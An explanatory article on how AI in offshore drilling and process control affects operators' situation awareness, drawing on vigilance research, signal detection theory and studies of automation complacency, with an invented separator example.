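# Situation awareness and the operator's role in AI-assisted monitoring of offshore and industrial processes

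## The operator's job and what AI adds to it

On oil platforms, drilling rigs and process plants, a few people at screens supervise equipment that mostly runs itself. A control room operator looks after wells, vessels, pumps and compressors, and a driller looks after the drilling machinery. Researchers who study this work call both of them operators because they monitor and control a process as it happens. Both increasingly work with artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that analyses measurements, recommends actions or controls the equipment itself. They still have to notice when something goes wrong, which now includes problems with the software. How well they do this depends on their situation awareness, a term from aviation psychology for knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next.

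Norway has produced a good deal of material on how AI affects the operator's job. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), which regulates safety in the country's petroleum industry, has audited automated drilling. In 2024 the assurance company DNV carried out a survey of AI risks for the regulator.

### A shift at the screens

A control room shift begins with a handover that covers which equipment is out of service, which alarms are still active, and who is working where on the platform. The operator then has schematic displays of the plant showing live pressures, temperatures, flows, levels and valve positions. Ordinary automatic controllers do most of the adjusting. Each one compares a measurement with a target, called the set point, and moves a valve to reduce the difference. The operator changes set points, starts and stops machines, and sends someone to look when a reading seems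 odd.

Operators also do plenty of work that doesn't involve the process pictures. Aker BP's *Ivar Aasen now operated from Trondheim*, about a staffed North Sea platform run from an office building on land, lists the activation of work permits and the arrival of vessels and helicopters within 500 metres among the control room's tasks. Equinor's *Martin Linge on stream* (2021) reports that field operators at Martin Linge carry tablets to stay in contact with the control room in Stavanger. An operator on land cannot hear a pump or smell a leak, and so relies entirely on sensors, cameras and colleagues. Havtil observes that even offshore, workers have largely moved from using their eyes, ears and nose to judging predictions on a screen.

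The driller sits in a cabin beside the drill floor and watches the weight on the drill bit, the speed and torque of rotation, the pump pressure, and the volume of drilling mud in the tanks. The pumps send this heavy fluid down the pipe and it returns up the outside. Its weight holds back the oil, gas and water in the rock. If more mud comes back than the pumps send down, fluid from the rock may be entering the well, which drillers call a kick. The driller has to recognise the kick, stop drilling, check the flow and close the blowout preventer, a stack of heavy valves on top of the well.

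An alarm is a sound or light that alerts the operator to a fault or deviation needing a timely response. An automatic shutdown acts without the operator. Sensors measure a pressure or level, and a logic unit closes a valve or stops a machine if the value passes a fixed limit. The operator then confirms that everything closed as it should and looks for the cause. Process plants rely heavily on these shutdowns, whereas closing in a well after a kick usually still depends on the driller.

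Both devices work only for conditions that somebody foresaw and that a sensor can register. The DNV survey *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024) points out that an algorithm will not necessarily set off an alarm in a situation outside its training. Somebody then has to work out from the other available information that something is wrong.

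### An example: two operators and a separator

The example here is an invented offshore platform with a small crew. The flow from its wells goes into a separator, a vessel in which gas rises to the top, water sinks to the bottom and oil floats between them. Two operators supervise the platform from a control room onshore. One watches the process while the other handles permits, boats and phone calls, and they swap roles halfway through the shift. This staffing is realistic, since Equinor's *Norway's first platform to be remotely-operated from land* (2017) reports 14 operators on seven shifts for the Valemon platform, or two per shift.

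The liquid level in the separator is normally 50 per cent of the measuring range. A high alarm sounds at 70 per cent, and at 85 per cent an automatic shutdown closes the inlet, because liquid that leaves with the gas can wreck the compressor downstream. A low alarm sounds at 30 per cent. At 15 per cent another shutdown closes the oil outlet, since gas escaping that way could burst a vessel built for lower pressure. The shutdowns have their own sensors and valves.

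An AI system uses the same measurements as the ordinary controllers, plus data from the wells, to calculate which level and pressure set points will separate the flow best. In advisory mode, it recommends set points and an operator accepts or rejects each one. In automatic mode, it applies them itself while the operators supervise. It cannot change the shutdown limits in either mode.

Mica Endsley, the American engineer whose definition of situation awareness is now the usual one, divides it into three levels. The first is perceiving the relevant facts. The operator sees that the separator level has risen from 50 to 65 per cent in ten minutes and that the oil outlet valve is almost fully open. The second is understanding what those facts mean. More liquid is arriving than the outlet can carry away, and the controller can barely open the valve any further. The third is projecting what will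 happen next. At 1.5 percentage points a minute, the alarm will sound in a little over three minutes and the shutdown will come in about thirteen, unless someone cuts back a well.

AI complicates the second level of situation awareness in particular. When the system is in automatic mode, the liquid level may also be rising because the AI raised the set point. An operator who knows the process can rule this out, because the controller would close the outlet valve to raise the level, and this valve is open. But the operator has to think to check the valve. Someone who reads the level correctly but assumes that the AI raised it has misunderstood the situation.

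### Five kinds of system, and where AI enters

Markussen and colleagues group the programmable systems that can contribute to a major accident into five kinds. They call all five safety-related, even those meant mainly for efficiency, because wrong information from a planning tool can also lead to an accident. The third column gives examples from the invented separator.

| Kind of system | What it does | At the separator | Where AI enters |
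|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Detects a dangerous condition and brings the process to a safe state | Closes the inlet at 85 per cent | Unlikely in the short term; later perhaps as an addition where only a person can trigger the function today |
| Control and monitoring | Regulates the process | Holds the level at its set point | Adjusting drilling parameters, operating valves and pumps |
| Advisory | Analyses data and suggests actions to the operator | Recommends a new set point | Optimising production and energy use |
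| Planning | Coordinates operations and maintenance | Schedules the next inspection of the vessel | Predicting maintenance needs, allocating people and equipment |
| Condition monitoring | Follows the state of equipment in order to predict failure | Tracks vibration in the oil pump | Finding anomalies in sensor data |

The hypothetical AI system moves to a different row of the table when someone switches its mode. It is an advisory system in advisory mode and part of the control system in automatic mode, even though the software and the two people using it stay the same.

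Safety systems have to meet strict standards for how engineers specify, build and test them, but Markussen and colleagues found few established standards for advisory or planning systems. Companies are therefore introducing AI first in the systems with the fewest formal requirements. This makes sense as long as those systems only advise, but the survey also describes advisory systems becoming more critical as companies base more decisions on what software reports. For example, if a model wrongly classifies a faulty valve as healthy and the company services it less often as a result, the fault stays in place.

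"AI" is a loose term. The survey's examples include machine learning (software that finds patterns in data), systems that follow fixed rules, and hybrids that combine data with the physics of a well. Some of the official definitions it quotes are broad enough to include an ordinary simulation model. Much of what suppliers sell as AI-driven drilling is probably closer to physics-based models and fixed rules than to a chatbot.

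DNV was doubtful about using AI in safety systems for two reasons. A safety function has to demonstrate a Safety Integrity Level, a graded measure of how dependably it must work, and the development requirements for this are very hard to meet with AI. Shutdown logic is also simple, so the extra complexity of AI would be hard to justify. *AI on the fast track*, the regulator Havtil's own summary of the survey, repeats the conclusion.

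The judgement still appears to hold in 2026. A technical specification on AI in functional safety, the engineering discipline behind shutdown systems, is in preparation. The part with examples of application, ISO/IEC TS 22440-3, was still a draft when its comment period closed on 10 April 2026. In an undated conference abstract, exida, a consultancy in the same discipline, says the path to AI in safety systems is longer than people first expected and asks whether the proposed methods suit the task at all. No company named below claims to have put AI in a shutdown system, though this is weak evidence because companies have no duty to announce it.

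### Four stages of automation

AI in the same kind of system can do more or less of the work. To describe how much it does, human factors researchers commonly use a scheme that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000 as *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. It divides a task into four stages: gathering data, interpreting it, deciding what to do and acting. A designer can automate each stage a little or a lot, independently of the others, and these choices together make up the degree of automation.

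In both modes, sensors and software gather data at the separator, and the AI interprets it by estimating how the flow from the wells will develop. In advisory mode, the AI also does part of the third stage by picking a set point, which the operator accepts or rejects. In automatic mode, it both decides and acts. The scheme shows that "the human makes the decision" can describe quite different jobs. An operator who receives a trend curve has to work out the set point, while one who receives a recommended value of 54 per cent only has to check for a reason to reject it.

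### What runs and what companies plan

The largest systems in daily use belong to the first two stages. Equinor (2026) says it monitors more than 700 rotating machines, such as pumps and compressors, with 24,000 sensors and software that predicts failures and maintenance needs. The company estimates that this has been worth 120 million dollars since 2020. It says it mainly uses "traditional" machine learning on its operational data. Nobody could watch that many sensors, so this software has mostly taken on monitoring that people would never have done.

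Drilling has similar tools. World Oil's *Aker BP expands deployment of AI-powered drilling surveillance technology* (2026) reports that Aker BP is extending software that interprets camera images, known as computer vision, across its drilling fleet to spot signs of an unstable well. In the United Arab Emirates, the national oil company Adnoc uses an AI platform from the oilfield services company SLB to monitor more than 120 rigs. According to The National's *Adnoc and SLB to use AI to cut workload across 120 rigs* (2026), the platform reduces engineering effort by 30 to 40 per cent and lets engineers support two to three times as many rigs "while maintaining effective oversight".

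Those two figures do not fit together very well. If each rig takes 30 to 40 per cent less effort, the same engineer can follow about 1.4 to 1.7 times as many. Following two or three times as many means either that the engineers had time to spare before, or that each rig now gets less attention than the saving alone would explain, which should worry anyone responsible for oversight.

Closed-loop drilling covers all four stages. The software measures the result of its own actions and corrects them without waiting for a person. Hamer (2025), in *Halliburton and Sekal deliver automated on-bottom drilling system for Equinor*, describes a well on the Norwegian shelf where software from the two suppliers steered the bit, managed the mud hydraulics and controlled the rig equipment. "On-bottom" means while the bit is cutting rock, so it excludes pulling the pipe out of the hole or running it back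 in. A year later, a group led by ExxonMobil automated more of the work on a well off Guyana. According to Offshore magazine's *ExxonMobil achieves milestone automated well placement offshore Guyana*, the system also interpreted the surrounding rock and chose the path through it, and the driller did not have to touch the controls in the reservoir section. World Oil's *Halliburton, Eni achieve industry-first closed-loop rig automation in deepwater Indonesia* (2026) describes an exploration well where the software worked with equipment that regulates the pressure in the well.

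Each of the three articles reports a first, more narrowly defined each time, and repeats the companies' claims about their own product. Together they are decent evidence that software can drill a section of a well by itself. A handful of wells is weak support, though, for Offshore magazine's conclusion that closed-loop systems are becoming repeatable standards. Simpler automated drilling control, which runs sequences of rig machinery operations under the driller's supervision, has spread further. Offshore magazine's *AI helping Equinor speed up seismic interpretation, well planning* (2026) reports that Equinor uses one such product, Novos, on several rigs, but that Havtil ordered the company in December 2025 to show compliance with the regulations before installing it on more.

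Yggdrasil, Aker BP's large North Sea development, is the case people mention most often as the future of this work, but it is not producing yet. Offshore magazine's *Aker BP switches on power from shore for North Sea Yggdrasil* reported in July 2026 that it was on track to start in 2027. It will have three platforms with few or no people on board and one control room in Stavanger. Operators there will be able to start the whole processing plant, run it and bring it to a safe state without manual work offshore, according to Aker BP's *Demonstrated the Future of Oil and Gas Operations*. The company promises to use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, in maintenance and planning from the first day. It plans to extend their use to more of the operation as the technology matures, with a high degree of autonomy as a long-term ambition.

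An executive at Siemens Energy, which supplies the control systems, writes in the trade magazine POWER that Yggdrasil aims "eventually" for start-up at the press of one button, and that human operators should keep the final authority in industrial AI. Havtil (2026) audited Yggdrasil in May 2026 and examined, among other things, how automation affects the operators' situation awareness. It found four nonconformities, its term for breaches of the regulations, one of which concerned the qualification of automated sequences. Remote operation is older and does not need AI, as Valemon, Ivar Aasen and Martin Linge show. Yggdrasil would combine a control room on land with automation that does much more of the work.

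### Havtil's claim about the operator

In 2024 the regulator Havtil wrote that introducing AI will increasingly reduce personnel to "a supervisory and passive role". That role requires people to stay vigilant, detect errors and react quickly when something abnormal happens, and Havtil argued that "simple monitoring fails to make optimum use of people's intrinsic strengths". At the time, it saw companies using AI mostly as decision support, with people still in control. Linn Iren Vestly Bergh, who leads Havtil's work on AI, nevertheless warned that attention can wander when the work becomes routine or when the answer on the screen clouds the supervisor's judgement.

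Havtil bases this claim on experience and cites no experiments. The claim fits closed-loop drilling well. As DNV describes it, people step in only for strategic decisions and when something undesirable happens, which is nearly the definition of a passive supervisor. The claim is less convincing for Equinor's pumps and compressors, where software monitors the equipment and people investigate what it finds. The two operators at the separator could end up in either position. In advisory mode, they still have to judge every change of set point. In automatic mode, they may go a whole night without touching the controls, and their remaining task is to notice a rare error by the system.

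## Why watching a screen makes poor use of an operator

Since the 1940s, psychologists have run laboratory tests of how well people do the simple monitoring that Havtil criticises. In a typical experiment, someone watches a display on which almost nothing happens and reports rare events. Within about half an hour, most people miss more of these events or respond more slowly, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It is less clear whether this also happens to control room operators, because their work differs from the experiments in important ways.

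### Mackworth's clock

The first experiments were meant to find out how long a radar operator on an aircraft should stay at the screen. Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes the test that Norman Mackworth built for this purpose and published in 1948. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white surface in equal steps, one every second, and occasionally skipped a step. Participants had to report the skips, which occurred 12 times in 20 minutes. Some watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

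After the first 30 minutes, people who kept watching missed many more skips, and their performance stayed at that lower level. Those who took a break recovered completely. Another group watched for two hours while waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and told them to try harder. Waiting for the message made their performance worse overall, but it improved sharply when the message came.

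The encouragement itself probably had little to do with this. Mackworth gave another group a second display, on which an aircraft entered a "danger zone" after an hour, and warned them to be on high alert for extra signals at that point. The warning made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a Dalhousie University review of 75 years of this research, concludes from Mackworth's work that a phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive did nothing.

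The review reproduces results on this decline from three laboratories that each showed people about 30 signals an hour. In one, people detected about 85 per cent of the signals at the start and 75 per cent at the end. In the other two, they started at around 70 per cent and finished just above 50, one after 80 minutes and the other after two hours. *Predicting Human Performance III*, an American report on the detection of simple visual signals, calls the loss small and finds it essentially complete after about 35 minutes. However, a fall from 85 to 75 per cent detected means two-thirds more misses.

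In a twelve-hour shift at the invented separator, each of the two operators would spend six hours on the process screens, far longer than the watches in these experiments. If the laboratory pattern holds, most of those six hours would come after the decline.

Watching a screen also slows people's responses. The review cites a 1958 experiment in which people responded more slowly as a watch of 40 to 50 minutes went on, and faster again after an interruption. In another experiment from the same year, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both the slowing and the misses. A slower button press hardly matters at a separator that takes minutes to reach its alarm, but a missed error does.

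### Hits, false alarms and the decision to speak up

Someone who reports fewer skips may have become worse at seeing them or more reluctant to report a doubtful one. Signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers adopted in the early 1960s, separates these two possibilities. It assumes that every event gives the observer some evidence that something is wrong. Real signals give more evidence on average, but some give less than some ordinary events do. The observer reports a signal when the evidence passes a personal threshold, called the criterion.

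Two figures describe the result. The hit rate is the share of real signals that the observer reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that the observer reports by mistake. Together they give the sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", which measures how well this observer can tell the two kinds of event apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It converts 50 per cent to 0, 90 per cent to 1.282 and 5 per cent to −1.645. Someone who guesses has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their d′ is 0. A stricter criterion lowers both rates but does not change d′.

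Suppose that the AI at the separator is in advisory mode and that one in 1,000 of its recommended set points is wrong. The operator catches 90 per cent of the wrong ones and challenges 5 per cent of the right ones, which is good performance, with a d′ of 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.93. But for every 1,000 recommendations, the operator makes about 50 needless challenges and catches an average of 0.9 errors, which works out to about 56 challenges for each error caught.

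If the system recommends a set point every ten minutes, the operators see 72 recommendations per shift. They needlessly challenge three or four of them, and get a wrong one about once in 14 shifts. For each needless challenge, they compare trends, perhaps call a production engineer, and then find that the software was right. After some weeks of this, most people would want stronger evidence before challenging a recommendation.

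If needless challenges fall to 1 per cent, which has a z value of −2.326, and d′ stays at 2.927, the z value of the hit rate is 2.927 − 2.326, or about 0.60. This corresponds to a hit rate of 73 per cent. The operator now misses 27 per cent of the errors instead of 10, despite being no worse at judging them.

Challenging recommendations less often is a reasonable response to experience. Per 1,000 recommendations, an operator with the stricter criterion makes 40 fewer needless challenges and misses 0.17 more errors, or about 230 fewer challenges for each additional miss. At five minutes per challenge, that saves about 19 hours of work. The stricter criterion is clearly the better choice if a typical error slightly reduces oil production, but a bad one if the error could wreck the compressor and nothing else would prevent the damage.

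Operators cannot easily tell from experience which of these situations they are in. They see at once when they have challenged a recommendation needlessly, but they may never notice a missed error, because the ordinary controller or a later recommendation can correct it. Even with the stricter criterion, they would let an error through only about once in 50 shifts, and they could work for months before a missed error had a visible consequence. This differs from automation complacency, since the operators in the example still check every recommendation.

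### What changes during a long watch

An operator can catch fewer errors because they adopt the stricter criterion, become worse at telling errors from correct results, or stop looking for part of the time. The table applies each change to the separator example. The third row assumes a 20 per cent loss of sensitivity, about what the psychologist John Swets reported in 1977 for experiments that found a significant loss.

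| What has happened | Wrong recommendations caught (per cent) | Right ones challenged (per cent) | Calculated d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90 | 5 | 2.93 |
| The operator wants better grounds before objecting | 73 | 1 | 2.93 |
| The operator tells right from wrong less well | 76 | 5 | 2.34 |
| The operator ignores a fifth of the recommendations | 72 | 4 | 2.33 |

A company that counts only missed errors can't tell these three problems apart. Even if it also counts false alarms, it will calculate nearly the same d′ for an operator who looks away a fifth of the time as for one whose judgement has deteriorated. These two operators need different remedies, because clearer information helps someone who can't tell good advice from bad but does little for someone who isn't looking at it.

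Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about which of these changes causes the decrement. In that year, according to *The vigilance decrement*, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers became more cautious but no less sensitive, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that sensitivity fell. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman proposed that both could be right, and that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a remembered standard, such as the normal loudness of a tone. He played people 15 or 30 sounds a minute for three 15-minute periods. They became more reluctant to respond in every version of the task, but lost sensitivity only in the fast version that relied on memory.

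The review describes a 1995 meta-analysis in which See and colleagues tested this idea. They pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. For each condition, they divided the fall in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of the random variation in the scores. The average was 0.73, which means that the fall was about three-quarters the size of the random variation, not that people lost 73 per cent of their ability. The median was 0.55, and sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions. See and colleagues concluded that loss of sensitivity was much more common than earlier researchers had believed.

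The size of the loss depended heavily on the pace of events. When people had to compare sounds or lights from memory, the predicted effect rose from near zero at the slowest rate, about five events a minute, to about 1.0 at sixty a minute. One recommendation every ten minutes is fifty times slower than the slowest of those rates, so the meta-analysis provides very little evidence about an operator who checks set points.

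The sensitivity measure d′ is also unstable when the false-alarm rate is close to zero, as it was in many of these studies. If the hit rate stays the same, a drop in false alarms from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises d′ by 0.76, and a handful of button presses could account for that drop. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* cites recent work in which changes in people's willingness to respond looked like lost sensitivity.

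Newer experiments have not settled the argument. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched a stream of grey images and responded when one stayed on the screen for 1.2 seconds instead of 0.8. They detected fewer of the longer images as time went on. In a May 2026 conference poster, *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues attributed the decline in their task to caution. A poster is weak evidence by itself, but this one agrees with the older results for slow tasks. At the pace of a control room, operators seem more likely to become reluctant to report a problem than to become worse at recognising one, and their attention may lapse at any point.

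### Tired or bored

Psychologists also disagree about why people become less attentive during a watch. Pattyn, Neyt and colleagues (2008) set out the two main explanations. One is underload, in which too little happens to keep a person alert, so their attention drifts. The other is depletion, in which continuous watching uses up a limited capacity for attention, so the person can no longer sustain the effort.

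Grier et al. (2003) point out that people who do vigilance tasks report a heavy mental burden on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task felt. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) combined these ratings with comparisons of different tasks, measurements of brain activity and studies of stress. People were less engaged and more distressed after the tasks, and harder tasks made this worse. The traditional view was that watching underloads people, which made it seem tedious but harmless. Underload alone does not easily explain the effect of harder tasks, which should hold people's attention better if the only problem is having too little to do.

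The ratings can't decide between underload and depletion, however, because forcing yourself to stay alert when nothing happens may also feel like hard work. Recovery after a break fits either explanation. The effect of Mackworth's telephone message fits underload somewhat better, since the message interrupted people without giving them a rest. The loss of sensitivity in fast tasks that rely on memory fits depletion better.

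Both explanations may be right for different tasks. The psychologist Michael Posner suggested in 1975 that fast streams of events gradually impair the processing of those events, while slow ones mostly reduce general alertness. He called this speculation, but if he was right, a quiet night at the separator is mainly an underload problem, while an operator who has to check a fast stream of alerts may face depletion. There is little reason to expect that an instruction to concentrate will help in either case.

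### What operators do in a real control room

Emilie Roth, who took part in a study of nuclear power plant operators, concluded that monitoring a plant in normal operation is closer to problem-solving than to a vigilance task. *Operator monitoring during normal operations* (1997) reports that the researchers observed and interviewed 27 operators at two plants for more than 200 hours. According to Roth, in *'Finishing the Interface Design'*, both plants were in Canada, one with almost entirely analogue, hard-wired instruments and the other with slightly more computer technology.

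Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000), in *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye*, found that the hard part of monitoring in these control rooms was picking out the relevant findings against a noisy background and following them up. Operators rarely faced the laboratory problem of detecting a faint signal on a quiet display.

Operators at both plants had worked out much the same ways of coping, despite the different equipment. They removed meaningless changes, made important information stand out, and produced information that the designers had not intended to provide. They also used the interface to reduce some of what they had to remember and work out themselves. Roth calls this "finishing the design".

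At the hypothetical separator, an operator might know that a well is due to restart at two in the morning. Before then, the operator puts the liquid level trend on a separate screen and sets a temporary alert at 55 per cent as a reminder to look. If a technician is testing one of the level sensors, the operator ignores jumps in its readings and follows another sensor. These actions depend on knowing what is happening at the plant, and someone watching Mackworth's clock had no way to use such knowledge.

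The British nuclear power station Sizewell B produced about 730 alarms a day of the more important kind, or one every two minutes, plus 5,970 for information only, according to *Synopsis*, a short colloquium paper on reducing alarms there. Half of the more important alarms in March 1997 came from just 70 points in the plant. Routine maintenance caused many of the alarms, and an operator who knows about the maintenance can discount many that would puzzle an outsider.

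The researchers later visited a more modern plant with more automation and more computer displays. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* describes about 88 hours with 11 operators, who actively kept their workload manageable. Computer-based control rooms also seemed to require operators to know more about the interface itself. The added automation had evidently not made these operators passive watchers, though nothing suggests that it resembled today's AI.

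### How far the laboratory results carry over

The field studies support the objection that vigilance experiments are unlike operators' real work. People in the laboratory watch for a meaningless event for an hour or two, usually with nothing else to do. Operators have colleagues, a history with the plant and a reason to care. They are also interrupted constantly, and interruption was one of the things that improved performance in Mackworth's experiment.

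The objection is a good one, but the field studies don't show that operators catch the problems they need to catch. Observation and interviews show how people work, but calculating a hit rate also requires a count of the problems they missed. A busy operator may also be attending to the wrong thing. *Monitoring Defects in Attention Allocations of Nuclear Power Plant Operators* (2022) attributes 35 per cent of errors in situation assessment to attention that was not in the right place at the right time. Operators can make such errors without becoming less alert.

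The criterion shift has better support outside the laboratory than the loss of sensitivity. In 1977, Swets reviewed about 30 signal detection studies of vigilance, roughly half of them from industry. Observers consistently became stricter about reporting a signal as time passed, but a fall in sensitivity was not very likely. Some of the industrial studies concerned inspection, which is more like approving a series of AI recommendations than like running a plant.

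The 2025 review and the 2026 poster both concern laboratory tasks, and direct evidence from operators who supervise AI would be better. Meanwhile, people are designing oversight around this kind of monitoring. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a framework in which people monitor an AI system's operation and output and intervene when necessary. They accept that oversight may not be humanly possible in some situations. In their account, error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and whether the available interventions work.

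The weak point could be how hard the errors are to detect. Linn Iren Vestly Bergh of Havtil warns that poor training data can mislead users, and that such errors are not always easy to detect in complex systems. The operator in the example started with a d′ of 2.93. If subtler errors lowered it to 1.5, the same operator would catch only 44 per cent of them while challenging 5 per cent of the correct recommendations. If the operator cut those needless challenges to 1 per cent, the share of errors caught would fall to 20 per cent.

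AI may also make control rooms more like the laboratory. The nuclear operators stayed active because they had noise to sort and problems to pursue. Software that filters the noise and adjusts the set points removes some of that work. When the separator is in automatic mode, the division of roles protects the operator at the process screens from distraction, but on a quiet night it also leaves the operator with six hours of a task quite close to Mackworth's clock test.

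## How error detection and reaction decline when a system does the deciding

People in vigilance experiments look for the signal themselves, whereas an operator who supervises automation watches software that usually deals with a problem before anyone sees it. According to human factors researchers, operators check the software less because it works reliably, and they gradually become less aware of the state of the process. They then take longer to notice a failure, and when they take over, they have to work out what has happened while controlling the process.

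### One night at the separator

Suppose the AI has run the example separator in automatic mode for three months without a mistake. The operator used to check the level, pressure and valve positions every ten minutes, but now mostly glances at the level. One night, sand begins to narrow the oil outlet. The level controller opens the outlet valve further to compensate, and the AI raises the pressure set point, which pushes the liquid out faster. The level stays at 50 per cent for four hours while the valve gradually moves from half open to fully open.

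Then the controller can no longer compensate, and the level starts to rise by 1.5 percentage points a minute. The high alarm sounds after about 13 minutes, at 70 per cent, ten minutes before the shutdown at 85 per cent. In those ten minutes the operator has to find out that the outlet is the problem, discover that the pressure is unusually high and why, decide whether to switch off the AI, cut back a well and send a technician to the vessel. An operator who had followed the valve position would have had hours to do this.

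The software in this example kept the level normal, as it should, and this removed the only symptom the operator was still looking for. Nobody fell asleep or ignored an alarm. Markussen and colleagues write more generally that when automation fails, an operator who is not up to date with the state of the system can face an unreasonably high workload in trying to restore control. They also warn that people may find it hard to spot an abnormal situation while the deviations are still small.

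At the separator, the independent shutdown would still protect the compressor, but some production would be lost. A driller who recognises a kick late usually has no such backup.

### Why people stop checking

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known test of the first link in the chain. In its experiments, 40 people operated a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The share it detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

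After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. One of the constant routines had low reliability throughout, so a good record alone cannot explain the result. People seem to settle into a pattern of checking once a system's behaviour stops changing.

When monitoring was the only task, the effect disappeared and people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. This suggests that complacency develops when other work competes for attention, which supports the division of roles at the separator. Half-hour sessions are too short to show whether that advantage outweighs the monotony of a six-hour watch.

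Failures in the experiment also had to be frequent enough to count. In the earlier example, the separator's AI gives wrong advice about once in 14 shifts, so the operators would see only correct advice for far longer than any participant did. If complacency can develop in 20 minutes, it should have ample time to develop over months without a visible error.

However, checking less is often sensible. Thoroughly checking all 72 recommendations in a shift would take six hours at five minutes each. A system that needed so much verification would not be worth buying, and an operator who skips most of these checks may be dividing their time well. Complacency means checking less than the system's reliability warrants, so anyone who alleges it has to establish how much checking would have been right, given how often errors occur and how serious their consequences are. A missed failure does not by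 itself prove complacency, which matters in accident investigations because investigators can easily conclude from the outcome that the operator should have checked.

Evidence from other settings is similar, with some exceptions. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, software that produces text or code on request. One described checking its work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Drivers of partly automated cars are a closer comparison to industrial operators because they also supervise a continuous process. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, call earlier findings on these cars mixed, although some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the system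 was on.

### Losing track of the process

Endsley and Esin Kiris's *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995) suggests that how much control operators keep while a system is working is a major factor in how much awareness they lose, and that looking at the process less is not the main cause. The researchers automated a navigation task with an expert system, software that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge, and then made the system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure.

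The researchers considered several explanations for the loss of awareness. People might have become less vigilant or more complacent, the automation might have changed the feedback they received, or they might have shifted from active to passive processing of information. The results pointed to passive processing as the most likely reason.

An operator who sets the separator level by hand has to estimate how much liquid will come from the wells. If the level then moves differently than expected, the operator learns that the estimate was wrong and looks for the reason. An operator who watches the AI choose the set point can read the same numbers without having made an estimate. In terms of situation awareness, this operator may perceive the facts without understanding them, reporting the level, pressure and valve position correctly but not realising that together they indicate a blocked outlet.

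If this explanation is right, having operators look at the screen more often will not fully solve the problem. A company could record where its operators look and find that they scan every display on schedule, yet they could still be slow to take over.

Changes in feedback probably contribute as well. An operator who closes a valve sees how quickly the vessel responds and gets a sense of how it is behaving that day. When software makes hundreds of small adjustments, the operator can't pick out the response to any one of them on the trend line.

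In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber had thirty people work on a simulated control task, varying how the work was divided between person and computer. The automation sometimes failed, and people recovered less well when they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. The loss in the navigation study seemed to come from no longer thinking through the decision, but this later experiment suggests that people also lose something when they no longer carry it out.

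### Complacency, automation bias and being out of the loop

Complacency, automation bias and being out of the loop are different problems, although people often treat the terms as synonyms. Complacency concerns how much an operator checks, automation bias concerns a judgement in which the operator follows the system instead of checking the evidence themselves, and being out of the loop concerns what the operator knows about the process and about what the system is doing. Markussen and colleagues describe complacency as the assumption that everything is fine and automation bias as the assumption that the system is probably correct, which are hard to tell apart in practice.

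Automation bias leads to errors of omission, where the operator fails to act because the system has not reported a problem, and errors of commission, where the operator does something wrong because the system recommended it.

| Problem | What it looks like at the separator |
|---|---|
| Complacency | The operator no longer looks at the outlet valve, although only the valve position would reveal a blockage in good time |
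| Automation bias, omission | The operator sees that the valve is almost fully open, but does nothing because the AI has not raised an alert |
| Automation bias, commission | The AI recommends raising the level to 60 per cent. Instruments downstream already show liquid in the gas, but the operator accepts |
| Out of the loop | The operator does not know that the AI has raised the pressure set point three times since midnight, or why |

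A complacent operator is complacent on every shift, even when the AI makes no mistakes, while an error of omission or commission happens at a particular moment when the system is wrong. An operator can also be out of the loop without trusting the system too much. For example, someone who takes over the process screens halfway through a shift may be suspicious of the AI and still need time to find out what it has been doing for the past six hours.

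Complacency and automation bias reinforce each other. An operator who has stopped checking the AI will miss evidence that contradicts it, an error of omission that resembles automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, treats the two as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central part.

The review also found that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. Automation bias can influence the decisions of teams as well as individuals, so a second operator is a less dependable safeguard than it seems, because both operators may assume that nothing is wrong when the AI raises no alert.

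### Where the loss is greatest

The experiments described so far each compare a few arrangements. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments to find out how the degree of automation affects workload, situation awareness, and the performance of people and automation, both in routine operation and when the automation fails. In the four-stage scheme, the degree of automation rises when software takes on a later stage or does more of the work within a stage.

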